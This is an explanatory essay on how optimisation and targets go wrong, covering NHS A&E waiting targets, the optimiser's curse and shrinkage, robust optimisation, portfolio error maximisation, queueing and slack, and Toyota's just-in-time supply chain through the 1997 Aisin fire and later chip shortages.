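The four-hour target, now set at 95 per cent of patients, still exists despite a plan by NHS England to abolish it. Black (2022) opposed that plan in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*. The NHS last met the target over a full year in 2013–14. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) puts the share of patients within the four-hour limit at 74.9 per cent in 2025–26, up from a low of 70.8 per cent in 2022–23. Waits of 12 hours or more have risen from about 3 per cent before the pandemic to about 10 per cent, just within a new target of no more than 10 per cent.

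A&E attendances rose from 21.8 million in 2013–14 to 28 million in 2025–26. Multiplying these totals by the percentage of patients who left within four hours gives about 21 million in both years, so almost all the growth was in waits of over four hours.

The main obstacle to shorter A&E waits now seems to be a lack of free beds elsewhere in the hospital, which managers can't fix by speeding up work in A&E, even when they fear for their jobs. Hospitals fill 92 per cent of their beds on average, while emergency doctors recommend 85 per cent. In April 2026, patients who were well enough to leave took up about one bed-day in seven. Auditors had already seen this problem in 2004, when 23 per cent of patients who needed admission still spent more than four hours in A&E.

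Since 2023 NHS England has set easier interim targets that apply only to March, which has revived an old weakness. The March 2026 result was 77.1 per cent, just short of the 78 per cent target but better than the year as a whole. In Galloway's *The four-hour A&E target is a sham*, an emergency doctor alleges that hospitals game the March figures, though this is an opinion piece, not an audit. The next target, 85 per cent by 2028–29, is an annual average, so a good March will no longer be enough to meet it.

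The national four-hour figure for emergency care combines very different patients. In 2025–26, major emergency departments dealt with 60.9 per cent of their patients within four hours, while minor injury centres managed about 97 per cent. If those centres treated another million people at the same speed, the national figure would rise from 74.9 to about 75.7 per cent, although no one in a major department would be seen any sooner.

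## Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A plan can fail even if nobody games a target or falsifies a report. Suppose a ministry has ten proposals for a new steelworks, and its engineers estimate the yearly profit of each one honestly and competently. Some of their estimates will still be too high and others too low. The ministry picks the proposal with the highest estimate, and a proposal is more likely to come top if the engineers overestimated its profit. The steelworks will therefore probably earn less than the ministry expects.

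The option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

### How large the curse is

Write *v*(*x*) for the true value of option *x* and *e*(*x*) for the planner's estimate of it, and suppose each estimate is right on average. Call the truly best option *b* and the option with the highest estimate *w*, for winner. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, by definition. The best option's estimate equals its true value on average. And no option, including the winner, is truly worth more than the best one. So

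average *e*(*w*) ≥ average *e*(*b*) = *v*(*b*) ≥ average *v*(*w*).

The estimate for the top-ranked option is therefore too high on average, unless the option that is actually best always ranks first. This doesn't require the errors to be independent or to follow any particular distribution.

The size of the gap is easiest to calculate when all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's estimate is then too high by the largest of *n* random errors, which averages

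∫ *x* · *n* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*,

where φ is the normal density and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single error is below *x*. The integral averages over every possible size of the largest error, weighting each size by how likely it is that one error has that size and all the others are smaller.

| Number of equally good options | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
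| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

If the engineers' estimates have a standard error of 20 million roubles, the best-looking of ten equally good proposals will fall short of its estimate by about 31 million on average. Comparing more proposals increases the average shortfall, though slowly, which matters for AI systems because they can compare far more plans than people can.

The curse weakens when the options really differ, because the best one can then win without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) covers three options with equally spaced true values. If the gap between neighbours is one standard deviation of the error, the winner disappoints by 0.54 on average and is the right choice 73 per cent of the time. With a gap of three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent. (The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54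 because of a mistake in its simulation, so it had underestimated the disappointment.)

A disappointing choice isn't necessarily a wrong one. If the ten proposals are equally good, the ministry loses nothing by picking whichever looks best, unless it has already promised someone the extra money the plan seemed to offer. It does lose if all ten are worse than building nothing. If each would lose 10 million a year, the best-looking one will still seem, on average, to earn about 21 million. Kantorovich's remark about eggs needs a similar qualification. Choosing the 500 eggs that look largest is sensible, but their total weight will probably be less than the sum of their measurements.

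### Correcting the estimates

The remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed is to combine each estimate with what the planner knew beforehand. Suppose steelworks of this kind earn *m* on average, with a standard deviation of τ, and the estimate *e* has a standard error of σ. If both distributions are normal, the best guess at the true value is

*m* + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (*e* − *m*).

The fraction is between 0 and 1, so the formula pulls every estimate towards the average, and it pulls hardest on the least accurate ones. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and they call the knowledge expressed by *m* and τ a prior.

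Suppose comparable steelworks earn 100 million on average, with a standard deviation of 10 million. Engineers estimate that proposal A will earn 130 million, with a standard error of 20 million, and that proposal B will earn 115 million, with a standard error of 5 million. Shrinking the estimates towards the average leaves A with a fifth of its 30 million advantage and B with four fifths of its 15 million advantage. A is then expected to earn 106 million and B 112 million, so B is the better choice. If the two estimates had been equally accurate, shrinkage would have lowered both without changing their order.

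When the prior and the standard errors are right, the correction removes the curse. The corrected figures already reflect all the information in the estimates, including which proposal looks best, so choosing the highest one adds no bias.

Finding τ and σ is hard. A planner with many comparable proposals can work out τ from σ, because the variance of the estimates should be about τ² + σ². If 100 estimates have a variance of 500 and a standard error of 20, then τ² is 500 − 400 = 100, as in the example. But if the standard error is really 22, τ² is only 16, and each estimate should keep 3 per cent of its distance from the average instead of 20 per cent. A planner deciding on a country's first steelworks has no such group of proposals. Shrinking towards the group's average also doesn't help if every estimate is too high for the same reason, such as an optimistic forecast of the steel price.

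Organisations that measure many similar things are in a much better position. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a version of the correction at Meta. Their version removed more of the bias than existing methods, even when the data departed substantially from its assumptions.

### Plans with no room for error

Errors in the constraints can do even more damage. The best plan in a linear programme normally lies at a corner of the set of workable plans, where it meets several limits with no margin. The best plywood plan, for example, used every minute of both machines. If the planner's figures for such a limit are as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, the plan will break that limit about half the time. With ten such limits and unrelated errors, it will satisfy all ten only about one time in 1,000.

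A tiny error often hardly matters, because a machine that runs 0.1 per cent slower than expected produces only 0.1 per cent less. But it can also cause a huge violation of a constraint. PILOT4, from the NETLIB library of standard test problems, is a linear programme with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) examines one of these constraints, which requires a sum to be at least 23.4. In the optimal plan, the sum consists of one positive term of about 104,958 and seven negative terms that total about 104,935, which leaves exactly the required 23.4.

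The negative terms depend on coefficients such as 8.598819, which are probably measurements or forecasts that nobody knows to seven digits. If the true values are all 0.1 per cent larger, the negative terms grow by 105 and the sum falls to about −82, missing the required value by 450 per cent. With random errors of up to 0.1 per cent, the average shortfall is still 125 per cent. The model does not penalise a plan for depending on a small difference between two huge numbers.

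Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, checked how common this is by solving 90 NETLIB problems and then randomly changing the doubtful coefficients by 0.01 per cent. They left simple fractions and all coefficients in equations unchanged, since these are more likely to be exact. In 13 of the problems, the original solution now violated some constraint by more than 50 per cent of its required value. The violation exceeded 100 per cent in six of those, and reached 210,000 per cent in PILOT4.

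Those percentages can exaggerate the damage. A shortfall of 105 units is 450 per cent of 23.4 but only 0.1 per cent of the quantities in the constraint, and a real factory might cover it by buying a little extra material. Most of the 90 solutions also held up fairly well. But a planner has to run this kind of test to find out whether a plan is fragile.

A physical design is harder to patch up. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, computed the best settings for an antenna made of 40 rings, which had to pick up signals from one range of directions and ignore the rest. With exact settings, its calculated response to unwanted directions was 0.018, compared with about 1 for the intended ones. Random errors of up to 0.1 per cent in the settings raised the unwanted response to between 97 and 536, which would have made the antenna useless.

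### Portfolios that magnify errors

Investment is a good practical test of optimisation, because market prices soon show how well a portfolio did. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to choose a portfolio by trading off expected return against variance, a measure of risk. The investor must estimate each asset's expected return and variance, and how closely the assets move together. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the method tends to maximise the effects of errors in these estimates. It puts the most money into assets that seem to combine high returns with low risk, and investors are especially likely to have overrated those assets.

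DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give an extreme example with two assets that are really equivalent. Each returns 8 per cent a year on average with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. Now suppose an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent. For two assets with equal variances, expected returns *r*₁ and *r*₂ and a correlation of ρ, the optimal holdings are in the proportion

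(*r*₁ − ρ*r*₂) : (*r*₂ − ρ*r*₁) = (9 − 7.92) : (8 − 8.91) = 1.08 : −0.91.

These add up to only 0.17, so scaling them to 100 per cent gives holdings of 635 per cent and −535 per cent. The investor has to borrow and sell an amount of the second asset worth over five times the portfolio, then put the proceeds into the first. The portfolio's calculated return is 14.4 per cent a year, but its actual return is still 8 per cent, and its standard deviation has risen from 20 to 26 per cent. A ban on selling borrowed assets would have made the mistake almost harmless, because the investor would have put everything into the first asset and earned the same 8 per cent at practically the same risk as an even split.

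The published version of that study, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), compared 14 optimising models with the rule of putting an equal share into each asset. Across seven sets of market data, no model consistently beat equal shares. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the basic optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Investors usually have 60 or 120 months. Three thousand months is 250 years, and prices from that long ago would be a poor guide to today's companies.

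Several of the 14 models already used shrinkage or other corrections for estimation error, but they didn't consistently beat equal shares either. The model with the highest return per unit of risk ignored expected returns, minimised variance and restricted the sale of borrowed assets. That makes sense, because errors in expected returns do more harm than errors in the other inputs. But even this model's advantage over equal shares was not statistically significant in any of the seven datasets.

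*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison on six of the datasets, updated to 2023. The table shows monthly Sharpe ratios. A Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation.

| Assets | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised on the previous ten years | Equal shares |
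|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| US industries | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| International indexes | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| US market and two other portfolios | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 21 US portfolios, mostly grouped by company size and value | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| The same 21 and three others | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The hindsight figures come from choosing a portfolio and judging it on the same data. Investors who could use only past data did worse in every case, which is consistent with Michaud's argument, though trading costs account for some of the drop. Optimisation beat equal shares on the last two datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on the last one. On that dataset, however, optimisation did worse than equal shares by the study's other main measure of performance. More models than in the original study beat equal shares on at least one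 dataset, but none did so on all of them.

Other researchers have proposed rules that seem to beat equal shares. But picking the rule that did best on a few datasets exposes them to the optimiser's curse again. Bowei Li therefore designed a test that compares 13 such rules with equal shares across many datasets.

Researchers still disagree about how much this matters. In 2006 Mark Kritzman used two example portfolios to dismiss error maximisation as hype. Replying to his paper, Michaud (2019) simulated what would happen if investors had to estimate the inputs from 60 months of returns. In the example with eight national share indexes, the optimised portfolio's average Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 with perfect inputs to 0.30, while equal weighting scored 0.35. In the other, which had four very different assets, optimisation and equal weighting performed about equally well. Michaud runs a firm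 with a rival method, which is a reason for some caution. The fall from 0.37 to 0.30 is a real loss, but far less severe than the result in the two-asset example. Even in 1989, Michaud thought that optimisation beat many ad hoc techniques at fitting a portfolio to a client's needs, and he wanted investors to adjust the inputs and add sensible constraints.

### Robust optimisation and its price

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust linear Optimization* describes a firm that can make a drug from either of two raw materials. Material II is 0.05 per cent cheaper per gram of active ingredient, so under the ordinary optimal plan the firm buys only material II and expects a profit of $8,820. But the strength of material II varies by 2 per cent either way, while that of material I varies by only 0.5 per cent. If a batch of material II is 2 per cent too weak, the firm makes 2 per cent less of the drug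 and, because its margin is thin, loses about a fifth of its profit. Robust optimisation instead means choosing a plan that stays workable for every value of the uncertain data within a stated range.

The robust plan buys material I and guarantees $8,295. That is 6 per cent less than the figure predicted for the ordinary plan, but the ordinary plan averages less than $7,900 if weak and strong batches are equally likely.

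Protecting a plan against every error at once can greatly reduce its value, and is usually excessive because independent errors tend to cancel out. In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed protecting it against up to Γ figures in each constraint taking their worst values together, with the planner choosing Γ. They called the resulting loss in the objective the "price of robustness".

Suppose a lorry can carry 1,000 kg, and crates are supposed to weigh 10 kg but may be up to 1 kg over or under. If the planner allows for Γ crates that are 1 kg too heavy, the lorry can take *n* crates as long as

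10*n* + Γ ≤ 1,000.

| Crates that may be too heavy (Γ) | Crates loaded | Load given up | Chance of overloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0% | 46% |
| 20 | 98 | 2% | about 2% |
| 30 | 97 | 3% | about 0.1% |
| All of them | 90 | 10% | 0% |

The last column assumes that each crate is independently either 1 kg over or 1 kg under, with equal chances. Bertsimas and Sim also proved that, for any independent, symmetrical errors within the range, the chance of breaking the constraint is at most exp(−Γ²/2*n*), which is just under 1 per cent for the 97-crate load. So the planner can remove nearly all the risk while giving up less than a third of what full protection would require.

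These probabilities are useful to a haulier who sends out a lorry every day, but less reassuring to someone saving for retirement, who plays what Ben-Tal and colleagues call the "pension fund lottery" only once.

The loss in performance from robustness varies a lot between problems. For the NETLIB programmes, protection against errors of 0.1 per cent never worsened the objective by more than 1 per cent. For the antenna, the better of two robust designs had an unwanted response of 0.065 without errors, more than three times that of the ordinary design. But its unwanted response stayed at about 0.07 or below even with errors of 2 per cent.

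Robust optimisation protects only against errors within the range that planners specify. Ben-Tal and colleagues state the assumption that planners are responsible for a decision's consequences only when the true data fall inside that range. If crates can be 2 kg too heavy, even the cautious load of 90 could weigh 1,080 kg. The 97-crate load also depends on the errors being independent. If the depot's scales read low and every crate is 1 kg over, the load would weigh 1,067 kg.

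A planner can widen the range, much as engineers make the bars of a railway bridge 30 to 50 per cent thicker to allow for whatever their models leave out. But a wider range costs more, and the planner has to choose its width using another uncertain estimate. A spare lorry would help with these overloads whatever their cause.

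## Just-in-time production and the cost of removing slack

A spare lorry, a spare machine and a week's stock of parts all look like waste on most days. From the 1980s, manufacturers around the world followed Toyota in removing as much of this slack as they could. They saved a lot of money, but a fire or shortage at a single supplier could stop dozens of factories.

### Why spare capacity is useful

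Suppose one mechanic repairs all the machines in a factory. A repair takes an hour on average, but repair times vary and machines break down at random. The mechanic's utilisation, ρ, is the fraction of the day spent on repairs. At ρ = 0.8 the mechanic is idle for a fifth of the day, and a manager might want to cut that idle time.

Let *L* be the average number of machines in the workshop, either waiting or under repair. In the simplest queueing model, a newly broken machine finds *L* others ahead of it on average, so it spends *L* + 1 hours in the workshop. Since ρ machines arrive each hour, the workshop contains ρ(*L* + 1) of them on average. So *L* = ρ(*L* + 1), which gives

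*L* = ρ/(1 − ρ).

This is also the average wait, in hours, before a repair begins.

| Utilisation | Average wait, in repair times |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

Raising the mechanic's utilisation from 80 to 95 per cent produces 19 per cent more repairs, but broken machines wait almost five times as long. They wait even though the mechanic has enough time for all the work, because a free hour on Monday can't be saved for Tuesday, when three machines break down together.

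The same factor gives the time needed to catch up after a stoppage. If the workshop closes for a day at 80 per cent utilisation, it falls behind by 0.8 of a day's work. It can then make up only 0.2 of a day's work each day, so catching up takes four days. At 95 per cent utilisation, it takes 19 days. The same calculation applies to airlines after a storm, although Southwest Airlines' breakdown in December 2022 had other causes too.

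In a simple queue with one server, the average wait is proportional to the share of capacity in use divided by the share that is free. For English hospitals, with 92 per cent of their beds full, this ratio is 11.5. At the recommended 85 per cent it would be 5.7. Real waits are shorter than the ratio suggests, because a patient can take any of several hundred beds, but they also rise steeply as the last beds fill.

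In 1961 the British mathematician John Kingman published an approximation that covers other patterns of arrivals and repairs:

average wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (*c*ₐ² + *c*ₛ²)/2 × average repair time.

Here *c*ₐ is the standard deviation of the time between breakdowns divided by its average, and *c*ₛ is the same ratio for repair times. Both are 1 in the simple model. If breakdowns and repairs were perfectly regular, both would be 0 and no machine would wait, however busy the mechanic was. Halving both ratios cuts the wait by three quarters, so a factory can run at 95 per cent utilisation with an average wait of 4.75 hours, compared with 4 hours at 80 per cent in the simple model.

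A factory can therefore replace some of its slack by making its operations more regular, which is roughly what Toyota did. This works only for everyday irregularity, because a factory cannot control events such as earthquakes.

### How much stock to hold

The standard rule for stock comes from the problem of a newspaper seller who must decide each morning how many copies to buy. If being one copy short costs *s* and having one left over costs *h*, the seller should buy enough that

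probability of meeting all demand = *s*/(*s* + *h*).

At that point, the expected gain from one more copy equals the expected waste. The Soviet managers in Weitzman's analysis balanced the same two risks when they chose their own targets.

The answer depends heavily on *s*, which somebody has to estimate. Suppose a car factory uses about 1,000 brake valves a week, with a standard deviation of 100, and keeping a spare valve costs 10 yen a week.

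| What the planner thinks a missing valve costs | Chance of having enough | Valves to stock |
|---|---|---|
| 40 yen, for the trouble of reordering | 80% | 1,084 |
| 990 yen, roughly the valve's price | 99% | 1,233 |
| 2.3 million yen, the price of the unfinished car | 99.9996% | 1,445 |

Each of the three answers is correct for the cost entered. The last cost is probably too high, since the factory can usually finish the car later, but the first doesn't include the car at all.

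The rule also needs the right probabilities. Even the most cautious planner in the table holds only 445 spare valves, less than half a week's supply, because the calculation covers ordinary variation in demand and not a fire at the valve factory. Robust optimisation has the same limit. Lücker, Timonina-Farkas and Seifert (2025), in *Balancing Resilience and Efficiency*, add that high demand may have used up ordinary safety stock just before a disaster strikes.

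Some firms keep a separate stock for emergencies. Roche does this for its patented medicines, which have high margins and often no substitute. Makers of cheap generic drugs often don't, and their products run short more often. A shortage of a generic drug may harm patients just as much, but the manufacturer loses only a small profit, and it counts only that loss when deciding how much stock to hold.

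### How Toyota's system works

Just-in-time production means delivering parts as the factory needs them, so that it holds little stock. Toyota developed it after the Second World War. *Just-in-time for supply chains in turbulent times* (Choi, Netland and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The assembly line keeps a small number of every part. When workers have used some, they fetch the same number from the workshop that makes them, and the workshop replaces only what they took. Cards called *kanban* carry these orders back through the factory and on to nearby suppliers. At Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, visitors see hardly any car seats, because the supplier makes and delivers them as the line needs them.

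Small batches are practical only if workers can switch a machine from one part to another quickly, so Toyota found ways to change the dies in its presses faster. It also maintained machines before they broke, designed tasks to prevent mistakes and kept the production schedule steady. In Kingman's formula, these measures reduce *c*ₐ and *c*ₛ. A company that copies Toyota's low stock but leaves its machines and suppliers as unreliable as before gets long waits.

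Toyota also wanted low stock to reveal problems. Suppose a worn drill starts making the holes in a valve slightly too wide. If ten days' stock lies between the drill and the assembly line, the workshop makes ten days' worth of bad valves before anyone tries to fit one. With only two hours' stock, the fault shows up within two hours, when the workers can still trace the cause. A large stock also hides a slow machine or an unreliable supplier, because nobody downstream runs short.

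### The Aisin fire

On 1 February 1997, a fire at an Aisin Seiki factory in Kariya destroyed the only production lines for a brake valve that nearly every Toyota needed. Aisin Seiki was one of Toyota's closest suppliers, and the factory had been making 32,500 of the valves a day for Toyota and other carmakers. Each valve was the size of a cigarette packet and cost 770 to 1,400 yen.

*Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997), which draws on interviews with managers at six of the companies involved, puts the remaining stock of valves at about two days' supply. *Toyota Motor Shows Its Mettle After Fire Destroys Parts Plant* (Reitman, 1997) reports that most Toyota plants kept only enough for four hours. The larger figure may include valves in transit or elsewhere in the group.

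| February 1997 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Saturday 1 | Fire destroys the valve lines |
| Monday 3 | 20 of Toyota's 30 assembly lines stop |
| Tuesday 4 and Wednesday 5 | Nearly all the group's plants stand idle, while a small supplier starts making valves |
| Thursday 6 | The first two plants reopen |
| Friday 7 | The others reopen with one shift |
| Monday 10 | Output reaches 13,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day |
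| About a week later | Output returns to the planned 15,500 a day |

Hundreds of suppliers with undamaged factories also had to stop, because Toyota couldn't use their parts without the valve. Isuzu and Suzuki bought the same valves but kept working, because they had a few more days' stock and could switch to models that didn't need them.

Toyota recovered quickly because about 70 firms began making valves, most of them for the first time. They had no specialised machines and only incomplete drawings, so they adapted general-purpose machine tools. One of the firms was a sewing-machine maker, and another had six employees, who made their own drills. The firms started without agreeing on who would pay. Aisin later reimbursed their direct costs, and Toyota gave its main suppliers more than 15 billion yen in addition. The firms helped partly out of goodwill, but they also wanted Toyota's future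 business, and many were losing money every day Toyota stayed shut.

Toyota lost production of about 70,000 vehicles, worth 160 billion yen, because of the fire. It made up most of them with overtime and holiday shifts, which are also a form of slack, but Nishiguchi and Beaudet still expected unavoidable losses of 20 to 30 billion yen.

Holding five more days' supply of this one valve would have paid for itself even if it prevented a loss of this size only once in 400 years. The extra valves would have been worth about 230 million yen at the highest price. Storing them would have cost about 45 million yen a year, assuming annual storage costs of 20 per cent of their value.

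But nobody knew that this valve would be the problem, and a car has more than 30,000 parts. If the parts for one car cost 1.5 million yen, which is also an assumption, five more days' supply of everything would cost about 23 billion yen a year, as much as Toyota lost in total from the fire. None of the firms that Nishiguchi and Beaudet interviewed was considering giving up just-in-time production. On these figures they were right, but it would still make sense to hold a larger stock of cheap parts that every car needs and only one factory makes.

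### Earthquakes and missing chips

After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, Toyota's buyers traced its suppliers and their suppliers and found 659 damaged sites, according to *地震再次逼停丰田* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. In April 2011 Toyota built 78 per cent fewer vehicles in Japan than a year earlier. It took about four months to restore normal production in Japan and about six months abroad.

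Toyota then searched its supply chain for weak points and concluded that semiconductors were the weakest. Choi and colleagues report that it decided to hold six months' stock of every chip its cars needed. This is a sensible exception to just-in-time production, because a buyer needs more stock of a part when its source would take longer to replace. Dozens of engineering firms can learn to machine a brake valve in a week, but a new chip factory takes years to build, and moving a chip design to another existing factory can take months.

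The stock proved useful when chips ran short in late 2020. Carmakers had closed plants and cut their chip orders early in the pandemic, while people working from home were buying more electronics. When car sales recovered, other customers had already taken the chipmakers' capacity. Many firms then made the shortage worse by ordering more chips than they needed, as Soviet factories had done with steel. Choi and colleagues cite an estimate of $210 billion for the car production lost worldwide in a single year.

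Toyota held out longer than most of its competitors, but its stock was sized for a six-month interruption and the shortage eased only in 2023. After the stock ran out, Toyota cut its planned worldwide output for September 2021 by 40 per cent.

In October 2025 politics caused another chip shortage. The Dutch government, citing national security, took partial control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), published on a Chinese state news site, reports that weeks later the Dutch head office stopped sending silicon wafers to Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, China. The plant had handled about 70 per cent of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). China also restricted exports from the plant.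 Carmakers ran short of simple diodes and transistors, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico.

Nexperia's chips resemble the Aisin valve. They are very cheap, cars need them, and they take a while to replace because carmakers have to test any substitute. A few months' stock would have cost the carmakers little. Fourteen years after the 2011 earthquake and four years after the worst of the pandemic shortage, some carmakers evidently still didn't have enough stock.

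### What lean firms gain and risk

These cases show how a stoppage spreads, but not whether firms with low inventories do better or worse overall. Ortiz (2023), in *Spread Too Thin*, used news reports and company filings to identify when about 185 listed American manufacturers adopted just-in-time production. The full sample covered about 2,500 manufacturers between 1971 and 2019.

| Measure | Difference for adopters |
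|---|---|
| Stock relative to sales | 13% lower |
| Sales | 9% higher |
| Sales per worker | 7.5% higher |
| Variability of sales growth | 17% lower |
| Variability of employment growth | 23% lower |
| Extra fall in sales when bad weather hits a supplier | 8.6% |
| Extra fall in employment when bad weather hits a supplier | 6.6% |

The first three rows compare firms before and after adoption, allowing for trends in their industry. Ortiz acknowledges that lean production may not have caused the gains, because more productive firms may be more likely to adopt it. The two rows on variability are weaker evidence, because they compare adopters with other firms in the same industry, and those firms may have been less steady to begin with.

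The last two rows compare customers of the same supplier in the same year, which is a good way to isolate the effect of low stock. But this was possible for only 172 firms. In a looser comparison of 349 firms, the extra fall in sales was 2.5 per cent, which could easily be chance. Ortiz also knew only where each supplier had its headquarters, not its factories, which probably hides part of the effect. In a separate test, adopters' sales were 30 to 50 per cent more sensitive to rising order backlogs across the economy. Together, these results make it likely that lean firms are more exposed to disruption, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

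Ortiz then built a model of the whole economy in which firms pay a fixed cost each time they order materials. Just-in-time firms pay less per order, so they order often and keep little in stock. One version matches American data from 1990 to 2019, and the other matches the 1970s and 1980s, when fewer firms used just-in-time production. In normal times, profits are 8.8 per cent higher in the version with more just-in-time firms.

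The model represents the pandemic as a sudden rise in the cost of placing an order, large enough to cut output in the leaner economy by 2.2 per cent. Firms with little stock put off ordering, run short of materials and sell less. The same rise cuts output in the less lean economy by about 0.5 per cent. By the time both have recovered, the leaner economy has lost more than twice as much output in total, a difference of just over $300 billion.

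The size of that penalty depends heavily on the model. Ortiz's column *Spread too thin* describes a 2021 version in which output fell by 3.4 per cent with just-in-time production and 3 per cent without it, a gap of about $100 billion. That version had a different kind of cost increase and compared the lean economy with one that had no just-in-time firms. In the 2023 version, the gap shrinks from 1.7 percentage points to about 1 when both kinds of increase are included.

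Lean production still seems worthwhile in both versions. In the newer one, it benefits households by the equivalent of 0.38 per cent of their consumption every year. The $300 billion is about 1.4 per cent of annual American output, so on a rough comparison, a disruption as bad as the pandemic would have to happen about every five years to cancel the benefit.

### How a shock spreads between firms

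*Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat, 2016) examined American companies whose suppliers were hit by major natural disasters. These companies' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. The drop was largest when the supplier made something specialised, and the losses spread to the companies' other suppliers, as they did after the Aisin fire.

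Vasco Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, traced the effects of the 2011 earthquake through Japan's supply networks. Suppliers and customers of the firms it hit lost sales, as did firms further along the chain. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth over the following year by 0.47 percentage points, although the worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5 per cent of national output.

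Neither result is a test of just-in-time production, because shocks would also spread between firms that held more stock. But stock delays the spread, and a short stoppage may end before firms further down the chain run out. If every firm in a chain of five holds two days' stock of its inputs, a six-day stoppage at the first firm stops the second for four days and the third for two, and the last two keep working. If each holds only half a day's stock, all of them stop, the fifth for four days.

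### Why firms may hold too little slack

In that chain, most of the benefit of a firm's stock goes to firms further down. Suppose a supplier can keep a month's emergency stock for 3 million yen a year, and the chance of a serious fire is 1 in 50 each year. Without the stock, a fire would cost the supplier 100 million yen and its customers 1,000 million. The stock would save the supplier only 2 million yen a year on average, so the supplier, counting only its own losses, correctly calculates that it isn't worth keeping. But it would save the supplier and its customers a combined 22 million yen a year.

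Carmakers could pay for their suppliers' spare stock themselves, or write a penalty for late delivery into the contract. Toyota could have done either with Aisin, which it partly owned and knew well. But a penalty can't recover more than the supplier is worth, and a carmaker often doesn't know who supplies its suppliers' suppliers. Toyota had to trace many of those links after the 2011 earthquake had broken them.

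A car cannot be completed without all its parts. If each of 30,000 parts had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a long supply interruption in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of a year without any interruption would be 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. When an earthquake hits many suppliers at once, one supplier's large stock is useless if the others have run out. A supplier that expects this has less reason to keep a large stock.

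Lücker and colleagues list more ordinary reasons for holding too little stock. Managers often have short horizons, thin margins and no good estimate of how likely a disaster is. The savings from cutting stock appear in this year's accounts, while the benefit of keeping it may not appear until after the manager has left.

On the other hand, a firm with stock can win customers when its competitors run out. Toyota outsold General Motors in the United States for the first time in 2021, partly because it had more cars to sell. The economy gained less from this than Toyota did, since some of Toyota's extra sales would otherwise have gone to other carmakers. Firms can also hoard too much during a shortage, as chip buyers did. So private incentives don't always lead to too little slack, but they are most likely to when a part is cheap and its maker bears only a small share of the damage from a shortage.

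### The case for just-in-time

Choi and colleagues think that critics have blamed just-in-time production for failures it didn't cause. Dutch shops ran out of toilet paper in March 2020, but toilet-paper makers have never worked just in time. Their machines take a long time to set up, so they produce in large batches. Just-in-time production also doesn't require zero stock. It suits factories with steady demand and suppliers close by. Firms that buy parts from the other side of the world need buffers between the long, irregular deliveries and the steady assembly line, and Toyota has always kept some.

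As the defence says, many companies copied the low stock and ignored the rest of the method. But it goes too far in calling the press criticism "unjustified", because no failure could count against the method if every failure were treated as misuse. Toyota and Aisin practised just-in-time production about as faithfully as anyone could, with factories close together, and a single fire still stopped nearly every Toyota plant in Japan.

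*Creative Disruption?*, the Mack Institute's report on a 2023 conference, includes a stronger argument from John Paul MacDuffie, a management professor at the Wharton School. He argues that low stock causes frequent small interruptions, and that firms and their suppliers learn to handle large ones by dealing with these. Buyers who keep a few long-term suppliers also get more help in an emergency than those who constantly switch to the cheapest. With two Japanese colleagues, MacDuffie proposes that firms put competitiveness first in normal times and continuity first in a disaster. To do this, they need to protect their sites, practise repairing damage quickly, and know in advance who else could make each part.

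MacDuffie warns that firms that prepare too heavily for disasters may lose out to cheaper competitors, because "competitive pressures hit all firms every day". That is true, but it does more to explain why firms cut slack than to justify the cuts. If every carmaker had to hold the same emergency stock, none would lose customers to a rival by holding it.

The Aisin recovery is good evidence for the learning argument. The firms that made the valves were used to solving problems together, and engineers at Denso, Toyota's largest supplier, passed each solution on to the other firms. Nobody can say how much time these habits saved, because there is no comparable group with larger stocks and weaker relationships. The same habits couldn't have helped as much in 2021, because carmakers and their suppliers couldn't have built a new chip factory in a week, however well they cooperated.

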